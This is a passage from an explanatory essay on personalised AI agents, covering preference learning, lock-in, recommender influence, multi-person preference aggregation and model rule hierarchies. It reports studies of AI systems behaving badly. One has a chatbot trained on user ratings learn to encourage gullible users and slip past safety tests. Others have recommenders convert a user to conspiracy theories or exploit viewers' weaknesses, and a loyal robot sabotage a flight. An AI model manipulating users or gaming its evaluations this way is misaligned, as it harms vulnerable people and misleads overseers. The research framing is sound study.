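*Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, or PAHF, is a method that combines questions with corrections. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, published it in February 2026, before the Memory Trap experiments. It has three steps:

- **Ask.** The agent searches its notes about the user. If the request is ambiguous and no note settles it, the agent asks a question and stores the answer.
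- **Act.** The agent chooses an action using the request, what it can see, the notes it found and any answer it has just received.
- **Update.** If the user corrects the result, a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. The agent then revises the most similar existing note, or adds a new one if nothing is similar enough.

In the paper's example, an agent asks Kate what her favourite drink is, and she says Coke. The next day she is sleepy, and the agent brings Coke again. She says she prefers tea when she is sleepy, so it adds this to its notes. On the third day it brings tea, but she now prefers coffee and corrects it again. The questions fill gaps in the agent's knowledge, and the corrections fix notes that are too general or out of date.

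A theorem shows why the agent needs both. Suppose it carries out T tasks, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change K times. For each ambiguous task, it asks k questions, each of which divides the remaining possibilities evenly among q answers. If one correction is enough to fix the agent's notes after each change, the expected number of mistakes is at most proportional to

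K + γT / qᵏ

With 1,000 tasks, 20% of them ambiguous, three changes of preference and two questions with four possible answers each, this is 3 + 200/16 = 15.5. An agent that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to the 200 ambiguous tasks. An agent that never accepts corrections can keep making mistakes on a fixed share of all 1,000 tasks, because it has no way to learn that a preference has changed.

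Liang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users in two settings. In the household tasks, a robot had to fetch or put away objects for 40 users with unusual preferences. In the shopping tasks, an agent chose products for 20 users, or bought nothing if no product was acceptable. The agents first learned from each user and then took a test without feedback. The researchers then changed the users' preferences and repeated both steps. The table shows how often the agents chose correctly.

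| Method | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| PAHF | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the household setting, the agent that only asked questions did worse after the user's preference changed than an agent with no memory. Once it had a confident note, it no longer detected ambiguity, so it stopped asking and kept acting on the old preference. This failure did not occur in the shopping setting, where the same method improved after the change.

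Most of PAHF's success came from corrections. In the household tasks after the change, adding questions raised the score by only half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error. Questions were more useful at the start, when an agent without them had to learn by making mistakes.

The simulated users made learning easier than real ones might, because they reliably corrected errors. A real owner might put up with the wrong drink or move the mugs back without saying anything. PAHF also stores what people say they want without checking whether they would endorse it later, so if an owner snaps at the robot for clearing up after supper, it may record a preference for leaving the knives out.

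Corrections also come only after the agent has acted. That is acceptable when the robot has made tea by mistake, but not when it has thrown away the letters. The agent needs to ask before taking irreversible actions, but a note such as "do not ask for confirmation" would remove the ambiguity that prompts PAHF to ask.

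## How early guesses and habits become locked in

An agent with a note not to ask for confirmation has lost its main way of finding out that the note is wrong. Any machine that acts on what it has learned runs a similar risk of lock-in, where acting on a guess keeps the guess from being corrected. The machine may stop collecting evidence against its guess, or its behaviour may change the person until the guess comes true.

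### How a robot stops collecting evidence

Suppose dinner A pleases the owner half the time and dinner B pleases them 70% of the time. A robot serves each dish once, then always serves the one with the better record. There is a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance that A pleases the owner the first time and B doesn't. The robot then never serves B again, because B's record is zero and A's can never fall that low. Serving more dinners doesn't correct the mistake, because the robot learns only about A. If both first dinners fail, A may still be the first to succeed, which adds another 6 percentage points to the chance of getting stuck on A if the robot breaks ties at random. The owner of a robot stuck on A misses about 73 good dinners a year.

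Computer scientists call this problem a multi-armed bandit, after slot machines with unknown payouts, and they call a learner greedy if it always picks whatever looks best so far. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) examines whether people would try enough unfamiliar options on their own to prevent the failure. In its model, each new user sees the results of everyone before them and makes several choices, so trying something unfamiliar early on can benefit that user. However many choices each user gets, users may still abandon the better option for good. The expected loss therefore keeps growing in proportion to the number of users, unless someone else arranges for the neglected options to be tried.

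Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs that greedy learning can do well when circumstances vary enough, or when many options are nearly as good as the best. For example, if its owner has guests one night and a cold the next, a robot that judges dishes by their features would serve varied food without deliberately experimenting, and would learn from all of it.

### Neighbours, experiments and questions

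Data from other people can help the robot recover from an unlucky start. Suppose it also has records of ten trials of each dish in neighbouring homes, where A succeeded five times and B seven times. After the owner's good experience with A and bad one with B, the combined records are 6/11 for A and 7/11 for B, so the robot serves B again. An owner who never likes B will have two more bad dinners before B's record falls to 7/13 and the robot switches to A. The robot may serve B a few more times later if A has a bad run.

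The neighbours could also be unlucky, with a 15% chance that B succeeds at most five times in their ten trials. After the owner's bad dinner, B's record would then be 5/11 or worse. A's record tends towards 50%, so the robot might never go back to B. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) proves that greedy learning can fail even after many initial trials of each option. When the options are close in quality, the proven lower bound on the chance of failure shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, so a hundred times as many trials reduces the bound to a tenth.

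Alternatively, the robot can experiment by picking a dish at random one evening in ten. Even a stuck robot then serves B about 18 times a year, and B's record passes 50% after about 100 evenings on average. But the experiments never stop, so an owner who dislikes B gets about 18 bad dinners every year, far more than the few that using the neighbours' data would cause.

Thompson sampling wastes fewer dinners. The robot keeps a range of plausible success rates for each dish, draws one rate at random for each, and serves the dish with the higher draw. If the robot starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then after one success with A and one failure with B, it has a one in six chance of serving B next. That chance falls if B keeps failing and rises if B succeeds.

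Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, combined this method with a population prior. Their system picked questions for users of a university quiz app, starting each new user from the results of earlier groups. It gave those results a fixed weight, however many there were, so a large archive could not overwhelm the new user's own answers. In simulations, starting from earlier users' data improved the first recommendations. In a 25-day randomised trial with 713 registered participants, users of the system improved more over time than users who received random questions. The trial compared the whole system with random choice, so it doesn't show how much the experimenting contributed.

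Asking the owner is less trouble than serving a bad dinner, but the owner may know no more than the robot does. If they have eaten B only once and it happened to be bad, their answer will reflect that one meal. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still finding out what they like. The robot sees which options the person picks, but not how much they enjoy them. People who choose better on their own do not always do better with the robot's help, because the robot also depends on how much their choices reveal. For example, an owner who repeats a dish only after enjoying it tells the robot more than one who sticks with a favourite after several bad meals.

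These remedies work best together. The robot can use neighbours' data to choose which dishes deserve another try, ask the owner a question to rule out the ones the owner is sure about, and occasionally experiment to learn what it can't find out from either source.

### When the robot counts its own choices as evidence

A robot can also become too certain by treating its own behaviour as its owner's. In the thermostat example without habits, the population mean is 21 degrees and one person's data counts for half of the estimate after four readings. Three readings in a cold week average 23 degrees, so the robot sets the dial to 21.9. The owner leaves it alone for 30 days, and the robot records each day as another reading of 21.9.

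The estimate stays where it was, but the robot now treats it as based on 33 readings instead of three. If the owner then turns the dial down to 20 on three days, the estimate falls by only 0.14 degrees. It would have fallen by 0.56 if the robot had counted only readings from the owner.

An untouched dial is some evidence that the setting suits the owner, who would probably change it if they were really uncomfortable. But it is much weaker evidence than a setting the owner chose. The same applies to habits. If a robot puts the knives on the counter every evening because a tired owner once left them there, finding them there is only weak evidence that the owner wants them there.

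### When the machine changes what the person wants

An owner who used to be happiest at 20 degrees may come to want 22 after a winter at that temperature. The robot's initial guess of 22 was wrong, but it has become right because the owner got used to it. It is unclear whether the robot has served this owner well.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a standard model of decision-making, an action changes the state of the world and a fixed reward function scores the result. In their model, an action can also change θ, which represents the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same action can be good under one and terrible under another.

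Their main example is a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. Bob would score this at −100 at first, but at +100 each time once he has become a believer. If the system maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step, showing him the theories loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on every later one. Over three or more steps, the system gets a higher total by converting him.

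Using the scores Bob would have given at the start avoids this, but only if the system starts interacting with him before he becomes a believer. If it starts afterwards, the policy that scores best is to keep him a believer and to convert him again if he changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because by then he would say he wants more of the same.

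Carroll and colleagues compared eight meanings of serving a person's preferences and found a flaw in each:

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The machine gains by making them easier to please |
| The person at the end, looking back | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| The person at the start | They cannot change their mind |
| The person as they would have become without the machine | The machine cannot help them improve on that, and may still influence them badly |
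| The person at each moment, with no influence on their wants allowed | The machine may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person right now, ignoring the future | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| One version of the person chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version the person could become, none of whom may end up worse off than without the machine | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

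Even serving someone's original wants can make their life worse. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A machine that kept serving his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one even though he hated it.

Making the machine plan only a short way ahead does not solve the problem. A system that looks one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later disappointment. A system that plans further ahead avoids the clickbait, but it can also influence people in ways that take longer to work, as with Bob.

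*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and in any single step. For example, a thermostat might be allowed to move its owner's preferred temperature by at most one degree over its lifetime. Enforcing these caps requires estimating what the owner would have wanted without the system's influence, which nobody can observe directly.

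Influence can be good, and providing it is part of a teacher's or therapist's job. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. Most people would probably call that an improvement in Bob's case, but Bob would not have agreed while he was still a believer.

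### What recommenders do to their users

A recommender can reinforce habits without changing anyone's wants. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, simulated a greedy system that picks one video a day from 1,000. Each video has five features that relate to what the user enjoys, such as its genre, and five that work as tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

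exp(−(mismatch with wants)² − (mismatch with weaknesses)²)

so a video can hold someone's attention by suiting either.

A system that knew everything about its users got them to finish 77% of videos, while one that always picked the video they would most enjoy managed only 46%. On Gorman and Armstrong's scale of value to the user, where zero means the time was as well spent as it would have been on something else, the first system scored about −2.4 and the second about +3. A system that started out knowing only what users enjoyed served them worse over time, because it gradually learned their weaknesses too. The size of these differences depends on the scoring Gorman and Armstrong chose, but the direction follows from training on whether people watched, which rewards appeals to wants and to weaknesses equally.

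Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied real users in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined measure. For example, switching made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

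Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those accounts after returning to the chronological feed. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram had also switched the algorithm off and found no political effect. That result now looks less reassuring, because such a test would miss a lasting change that the algorithm had already caused.

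The effects on X were small, and neither switch changed which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side. The two groups may also have differed from the start, since only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, which was not the default. And because the feed pushed users in one direction overall, the study shows that a feed's influence can last, but not that a wrong guess about a person became self-fulfilling.

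### Training on users' own feedback

Companies can train chatbots on ratings from users, such as a thumbs up, instead of ratings from paid strangers. This feedback is free and reflects what each user likes, but it also lets the system learn what works on a particular kind of person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users reward bad behaviour.

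Researchers repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, users told the chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs. Most rated sound advice higher, but a minority, whose profiles hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement to give in higher. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while still giving everyone else proper advice. The same happened when cues other than gullibility distinguished the two groups.

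Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original, presumably because the test questions rarely resembled those users' messages.

Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings. When the chatbot had to book tickets with a broken tool, this filtering stopped it from claiming that the booking had succeeded, but it learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

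Williams and colleagues simulated all of their users, and they accept that some of the feedback was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because the model needed only a few susceptible users. Some later evidence supports them. Cheng and colleagues found that real people rate sycophantic answers more highly, the kind of feedback the simulation assumed. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment in which short conversations shifted people's moral values in a chosen direction, and the shift persisted. Together, these studies suggest that a chatbot could learn from a user's weakness and deepen it, though neither trained a chatbot on its users' ratings.

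Paid raters offer some protection because a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. This removes the risk to an unusual 2% of people, but the chatbot can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most people share.

### Whether averaging prevents lock-in

A machine can still get locked in when it learns from everyone. In 100 homes with the two dinners, if each robot learns alone, about 15 of them will drop B after an unlucky start. If all the robots share one record from the first evening and follow it greedily, the chance of an unlucky start is still 15%, but it then removes B from all 100 homes, leaving no home whose experience could reveal the mistake.

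If every home instead tries both dishes before any robot looks at the shared record, B has the better record about 99.8% of the time. Averaging therefore protects against one person's bad luck only while people's experiences remain independent. Once everybody gets what the average recommends, new data mostly reflect the recommendation. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites research on recommender systems that found this kind of feedback can make people's choices more alike and favour whatever is already popular.

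*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chatbots could lock in a whole population's beliefs and values in this way. Its mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements, and the AI combines everyone's current beliefs and tells people the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same measurements repeatedly.

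Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives each person's belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes certain of a wrong answer. Otherwise it converges on the truth. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the confidence they draw from old measurements by four. New measurements add only a fixed amount each time and soon make no difference. The group is stuck with whatever errors its first few measurements contained.

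Qiu and colleagues call this a fairly weak condition, since with 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to meet it. But if the AI gives each person's beliefs a weight of 1/(N − 1), so that it is no more confident than the average person, the product is simply λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. The danger in this model comes from an AI that treats repetitions of its own advice as independent opinions. The model also assumes one true answer that everybody can measure, which suits factual questions better than questions about what people want.

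The paper's simulation used 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Over many rounds, each copy consulted an "authority", which was the same model given everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group ended up near one extreme. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts that might have changed their opinions.

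Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of ideas in people's messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. This variety fell over the year in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of variety gave results in the same direction, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

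Qiu and colleagues describe these results as early evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users, and people may use it for different tasks. The study also measured what people wrote about, not what they believed, so a year of slightly narrower conversation does not show that anyone's views have become hard to change.

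If lock-in occurs, it would also make the damage harder to detect. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that data on how people decide without AI may no longer exist, which would leave no baseline for detecting a shared bias. A forum post, *Can AI learn human societal norms from social feedback*, suggests training models to point out when a view is disputed or uncommon without penalising the view itself. People with minority opinions could then still use an assistant to develop them. The author calls the post rough notes and did not test the idea.

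Giving everyone a personal assistant is not a way out either. Qiu and colleagues say that it only replaces one big echo chamber with many small ones. The model that Tomašev and colleagues built at Google DeepMind shows how this could happen. Each assistant keeps a picture of its user's values and updates it by a fraction λ of the gap at every step. The user's values move towards that picture with strength α, and towards whatever suits current circumstances with strength w. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, and we leave out friends and chance, these rules imply that the user's values trail behind by

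(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

Without an assistant, α is zero and the gap is v/w. With α at 0.2 and a slow assistant (λ = 0.05), the gap is five times as large. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, the gap is only 1.4 times what it would be without an assistant. Users may not notice the problem, because in this model they rely on an assistant more when it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

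The model contains no data about people, and it assumes that there is a best set of values for the circumstances, towards which people would otherwise move. Its main lesson, that an assistant should keep up with its user, also conflicts with avoiding over-fitting to passing moods. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that the right response depends on why someone's answers changed. If they reached a new view by thinking it through, the assistant should follow them, but it may be right to ignore a change that came from overlooking some information.

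## Other people's interests and the limits on personalisation

Over-fitting and averaging both lead a robot to misjudge its owner's preferences. A robot that tracked those preferences perfectly could still treat other people badly.

Suppose the owner of a flat tells the robot to stop checking the gas before bed because the check is a nuisance. Skipping it is worth 1 unit to the owner each night. On one night in 10,000, the check would catch a leak that would otherwise harm the owner by 4,000 units and the neighbours by 20,000 in total. On average, skipping the check leaves the owner 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 units better off each night and the neighbours 2 units worse off. The owner may know all this and still want to skip the check, so a robot that obeys has understood its owner correctly, and more evidence about the owner would not protect the neighbours.

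### Loyalty to one owner

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the early paper on inverse reinforcement learning with Ng, discussed this problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, using the example of a robot loyal only to its owner, Harriet. The robot frees up her evening by causing a computer fault that delays the plane of a dignitary she was due to meet, at the expense of everyone else on board.

If Harriet cares about other people, a loyal robot will take them into account on her behalf. Russell described this by adding a share of someone else's well-being to a person's own:

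U = (own well-being) + c × (other person's well-being)

Here c measures how much the person cares about the other party. In the gas example, skipping the check is worth 0.6 − 2c to the owner, so an owner with c above 0.3 would want to keep the check. The neighbours' safety then depends on how much the owner cares about them.

One remedy is to make the robot obey both its owner and the law. Russell doubted that this would be enough, because a capable machine could find harmful actions that the law doesn't forbid or that nobody can trace. People look for loopholes too, but most also have scruples, which a purely loyal machine would lack.

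### Weighing everyone's preferences

Russell preferred a machine that gives weight to the preferences of everyone its actions affect. He drew on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the machine's, meet the standard conditions for rational choice under uncertainty. Suppose also that the machine never chooses an option if another is better for somebody and worse for nobody. The machine must then act as if it were maximising a weighted sum:

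U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

With equal weights, the robot keeps checking the gas, because skipping the check has a total value of 0.6 − 2 = −1.4. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and people's choices alone do not reveal them.

Malice causes another difficulty. Suppose three neighbours dislike Bob so much that c is −0.5 for each. If the robot does something that costs Bob 2 units, each neighbour gains 1 and the total rises by 1, so a robot that maximises the total would do it. Russell followed Harsanyi in giving no weight to the wish to see others suffer. He found envy and pride harder to deal with, because people often value a possession partly because it is better than what others have.

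A machine that weighs everyone equally may also be hard to sell. In another of Russell's examples, a robot tells its hungry owner that she will have to make her own dinner because people abroad need help more urgently. Makers therefore have a commercial reason to build robots that favour their owners. This seems defensible within limits, just as people accept that a nurse looks after the patients on one ward, provided that the nurse doesn't steal medicine from another.

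### Several people and one robot

Even with agreed weights, the robot still has to find out what each person wants, and people who know that it will compromise have a reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem by extending Russell and Hadfield-Menell's earlier game, which had one human and one robot, to N humans. Each human knows their own reward function and tries to maximise only their own reward, while the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards.

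Suppose one flatmate wants the living room at 20 degrees, another wants it at 24, and the robot averages the temperatures they set on their dials. If both are honest, they get 22. But the second can turn their dial to 28 and get (20 + 28)/2 = 24, and the first can respond by turning theirs to 12, which brings the room back to 20. If the dials run from 10 to 30, the flatmates end up at opposite ends and the room stays at 20. The first flatmate gets exactly what they wanted only because 20 is the midpoint of the range.

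Fickinger and colleagues showed that feature matching, the method behind the result on like-minded teachers, has the same weakness. The robot reproduces the average of what its teachers did, so a teacher who wants the result φ* should demonstrate

N × φ* − (sum of what the others demonstrated)

or come as close to it as possible. A computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation offers no protection.

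No way of combining demonstrations fully solves the problem. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved a theorem about which procedures for collective choice are "straightforward", meaning that everyone has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. An earlier version of *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* applies the theorem to robots. If demonstrations matter to people mainly for their effect on the robot, every straightforward procedure that doesn't involve chance either allows only two possible outcomes or lets one person decide.

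In 1978, Gibbard extended the result to procedures that use chance. Such a procedure can be straightforward only if it is a random mixture of procedures that allow only two outcomes and procedures in which one person chooses. For example, the robot could toss a coin and obey the winner. Neither flatmate would then gain by lying, but the room would never be at 22.

The theorem assumes that people could have almost any preferences. If each person instead has one favourite temperature and likes others less the further they are from it, three flatmates can use the median without giving anyone a reason to lie. If they want 20, 21 and 24 degrees, the robot chooses 21, and the third flatmate cannot change this by asking for 30. Payments between people can also make honesty worthwhile. Fickinger and colleagues set both remedies aside, because preferences over real tasks rarely have such a simple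 shape and their model has no payments.

### Making it costly to mislead the robot

Their own remedy is to learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Someone who exaggerates with the thermostat has to sit in a room at 28 degrees. Each person then maximises

β × (reward from own actions) + (reward from the robot's later actions)

where β is how much they care about the first part relative to the second. Suppose that every possible course of action is worth a whole number of points from 0 to M. Misleading the robot costs a person at least β points and gains them at most M, so if β is greater than M, nobody benefits from it. Fickinger and colleagues call such an arrangement "collegial".

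A smaller β can still help. Suppose three flatmates vote on where to keep the bin, with ties broken at random. One flatmate values the three places at 0.6, 0.38 and 0.02, while one of the others votes for the second place and the other for the third. If the first flatmate votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to them on average. Voting for the second place instead gets them that place, worth 0.38. But if voting for a place means using it for a while, with β = 1, the dishonest vote also loses them 0.6 − 0.38 = 0.22, so honesty is better. The share of all possible values for the three places that can make a dishonest vote worthwhile falls from a third to a ninth.

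Fickinger and colleagues use Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, as a real example. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks without giving anything up themselves. The researchers argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts.

The condition on β is hard for a household robot to meet. If a flatmate demonstrates for one week and the robot then serves the household for ten years, the demonstration takes up about one week in 520. A β above 1 would mean that the chores the owners did themselves mattered more to them than everything the robot did afterwards, in which case they would have little reason to own a robot.

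Honest demonstrations also reveal only each person's favourite. Suppose one flatmate values three dinners at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second dinner has the highest total, 0.8, but neither flatmate would cook it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest a procedure in which people take turns to choose and get a reward only for options they have not chosen before, so that they work down their order of preference. This limits the worst-case loss, though the limit gets weaker as the number of options grows. The model also assumes that people pursue their wants without error, so the robot would mistake even an honest flatmate's habit for a preference.

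### Common rules and personal choices

A robot's maker can avoid comparing everyone's preferences at every step by dividing the problem into two levels. Rules that apply to the whole population determine a set of allowed actions, C. The robot then uses what it has learned about its owner, h, to choose among them:

choose the action a in C with the highest r_h(a)

If C excludes actions that put neighbours at serious risk, the robot checks the gas no matter how little its owner cares. Over-fitting to the owner can then cause harm only through actions that C allows. How well this protects other people depends largely on who decides what C contains.

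Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of rules for chatbots in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models* (2024). Governments and international bodies set the first tier by law, and nobody can opt out of it. The organisations that provide a chatbot set the second, which might include a ban on insults that the law allows. Users decide the rest. Kirk and colleagues wanted to keep benefits of personalisation, such as autonomy and better service for neglected groups, while limiting risks such as polarisation, loss of privacy and reinforcement of people's biases.

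Gârbacea's position paper argues against aggregation but also accepts that personalisation needs limits. It lists manipulation, filter bubbles and value lock-in among the dangers, and calls for responsible development that respects "both individual autonomy and collective safety". Developers would presumably have to decide how to balance the two.

OpenAI sets limits for its own models in the Model Spec, its public description of how they should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI explained that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Constantin's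 *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most of the rules are defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

| Kind of rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|
| Firm limits | OpenAI only |
| Instructions for a particular application | Its developer, within OpenAI's limits |
| User-level principles | The user, by asking explicitly |
| Guidelines | Anyone above, and the context can also outweigh them |

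OpenAI also limits what a model may do with its guesses about a user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it should not treat that predicted regret as a decision the user has already made. A thermostat that followed this rule would suggest that its owner might be happier at 20 degrees but leave the dial at 22. The rule therefore restricts how a machine may correct a person's habits, even when it has identified them correctly.

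Under other guidance that addresses over-fitting more directly, the model should use a person's history without overgeneralising from it or overriding the details of a request. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer that the user wants this from what it thinks they want to hear.

OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully meet these aims. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and the public might not always choose the rules that serve this goal.

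### Hard cases

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers. They therefore do not teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases, and a household robot would face many of those.

If an owner wants to skip a safety check that protects only the owner, such as a check that the bath is not too hot, the robot can give a warning and then obey. A gas check also protects the neighbours, who have not agreed to the risk, so it belongs in the common rules. But this protects the neighbours only if somebody has written a rule that covers the check. The latest Model Spec lets users override the principle of controlling side effects, which they previously could not do. Mowshowitz regrets this change, although an AI model rated it as making no practical difference. Any permission should also be narrow, since Liang and colleagues found that permission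 given for small chores spread to much more serious tasks.

A household that disagrees is harder for the two-level design, because no single owner's preferences can decide the rest. OpenAI's ranking does not settle disagreements between two flatmates who are both users. The robot can personalise their bedrooms, but they share the living room, where each again has an incentive to exaggerate. They could agree on a procedure beforehand, such as taking turns, and the maker could prevent whoever set up the account from controlling everything. The robot would also need to keep what each of them tells it private. OpenAI tells its models not to reveal private information when they use what they remember, and a robot that followed this rule would not repeat one flatmate's complaints to the other.

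The common rules should not simply reflect what most people like, because they could then override minority customs. Suppose a family keeps separate dishes for meat and dairy, and this is worth 5 units to them. If 1,000 people each dislike the custom by 0.01 units, their total dislike of 10 units outweighs the family's 5 in a simple sum. Under the two-level design, the family's robot follows the custom as long as the rules forbid only harm. But people disagree about what counts as harm, and a majority could still ban the custom by voting that it is harmful.

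Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured such disagreement among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The participants rated chatbot answers about gender-related topics on five-point scales. People who rated the same answer disagreed in 85% of cases, counting any difference in score. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

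How developers combine such ratings affects the model. Training on every rating reduced toxicity, as scored by a language model, about 53% more than training on the majority verdict. People within a group also disagreed, so a separate rule for each group would not resolve the disagreement. Agreement about toxicity within groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

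The two-level design gives a moral reformer some protection. Someone who thinks that keeping hens in cages is a serious wrong can have the robot buy other food and help write pamphlets, but can't have it break into a farm. The robot doesn't have to decide whether the reformer is right, which it couldn't judge from the rarity of the view because fanatics also hold rare views.

But this works badly if the common rules are unjust. In the United States before the Civil War, the law required people to help return those who had escaped from slavery. A robot bound by that law would have had to refuse an abolitionist owner and help the slave-catchers. Rules that only forbid the robot from doing harm are safer here than rules that require it to enforce the majority's morality, because the robot could at least refuse to take part. Reformers also need a way to get the rules changed. OpenAI invites the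 public to say where they disagree with its Model Spec, but the company still decides what goes in it.

### The case for autonomy and the case for common rules

The strongest argument for individual autonomy rests on the power a company has when its rules govern assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, because its mistakes about how to live affect all of them at once. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that training models to follow the company's own view of what is good for society would put it in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Another argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than a rule-maker does.

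The reply is that the neighbours have autonomy too, and the owner's choice about the gas takes some of it away. A machine that defers to its owner may also be deferring to a preference it created, as with Bob and the conspiracy theories. These points support limits on harm to others and on manipulation, but they give little reason to regulate harmless preferences, such as where someone keeps their mugs.

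The strongest argument for common rules is that loyal robots can leave their own owners worse off. Suppose a building has ten flats, each with a robot that can run a noisy washing machine at night. Running it benefits the robot's owner by 3 units and harms each of the nine other households by 1. Every loyal robot runs the machine, because its owner is 3 units better off whatever the others do, and each household ends up with 3 − 9 = −6. A shared ban on washing at night would leave every owner better off by their own standards, and no amount of personalisation could achieve this while each robot acted separately. Common rules can also protect abilities that personal training damages, such as the safety judgement that Dong and colleagues saw decline.

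Whoever writes the rules limiting personalisation may get them wrong or write them to suit themselves. A ban on night-time washing, for example, is harder on a nurse who alternates between day and night shifts. The households in one building could make an exception for the nurse, but a company writing rules for the whole world probably wouldn't know one was needed. This is a reason to let the people affected decide local matters, and to reserve the widest rules for serious harms about which there is broad agreement.

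### Whether preferences are the right target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues dispute the idea that a machine should satisfy one person's preferences, or the combined preferences of many. They argue that preferences are a poor summary of what matters to people. A person may prefer one job to another out of ambition, duty or fear, but a reward function records only the ranking.

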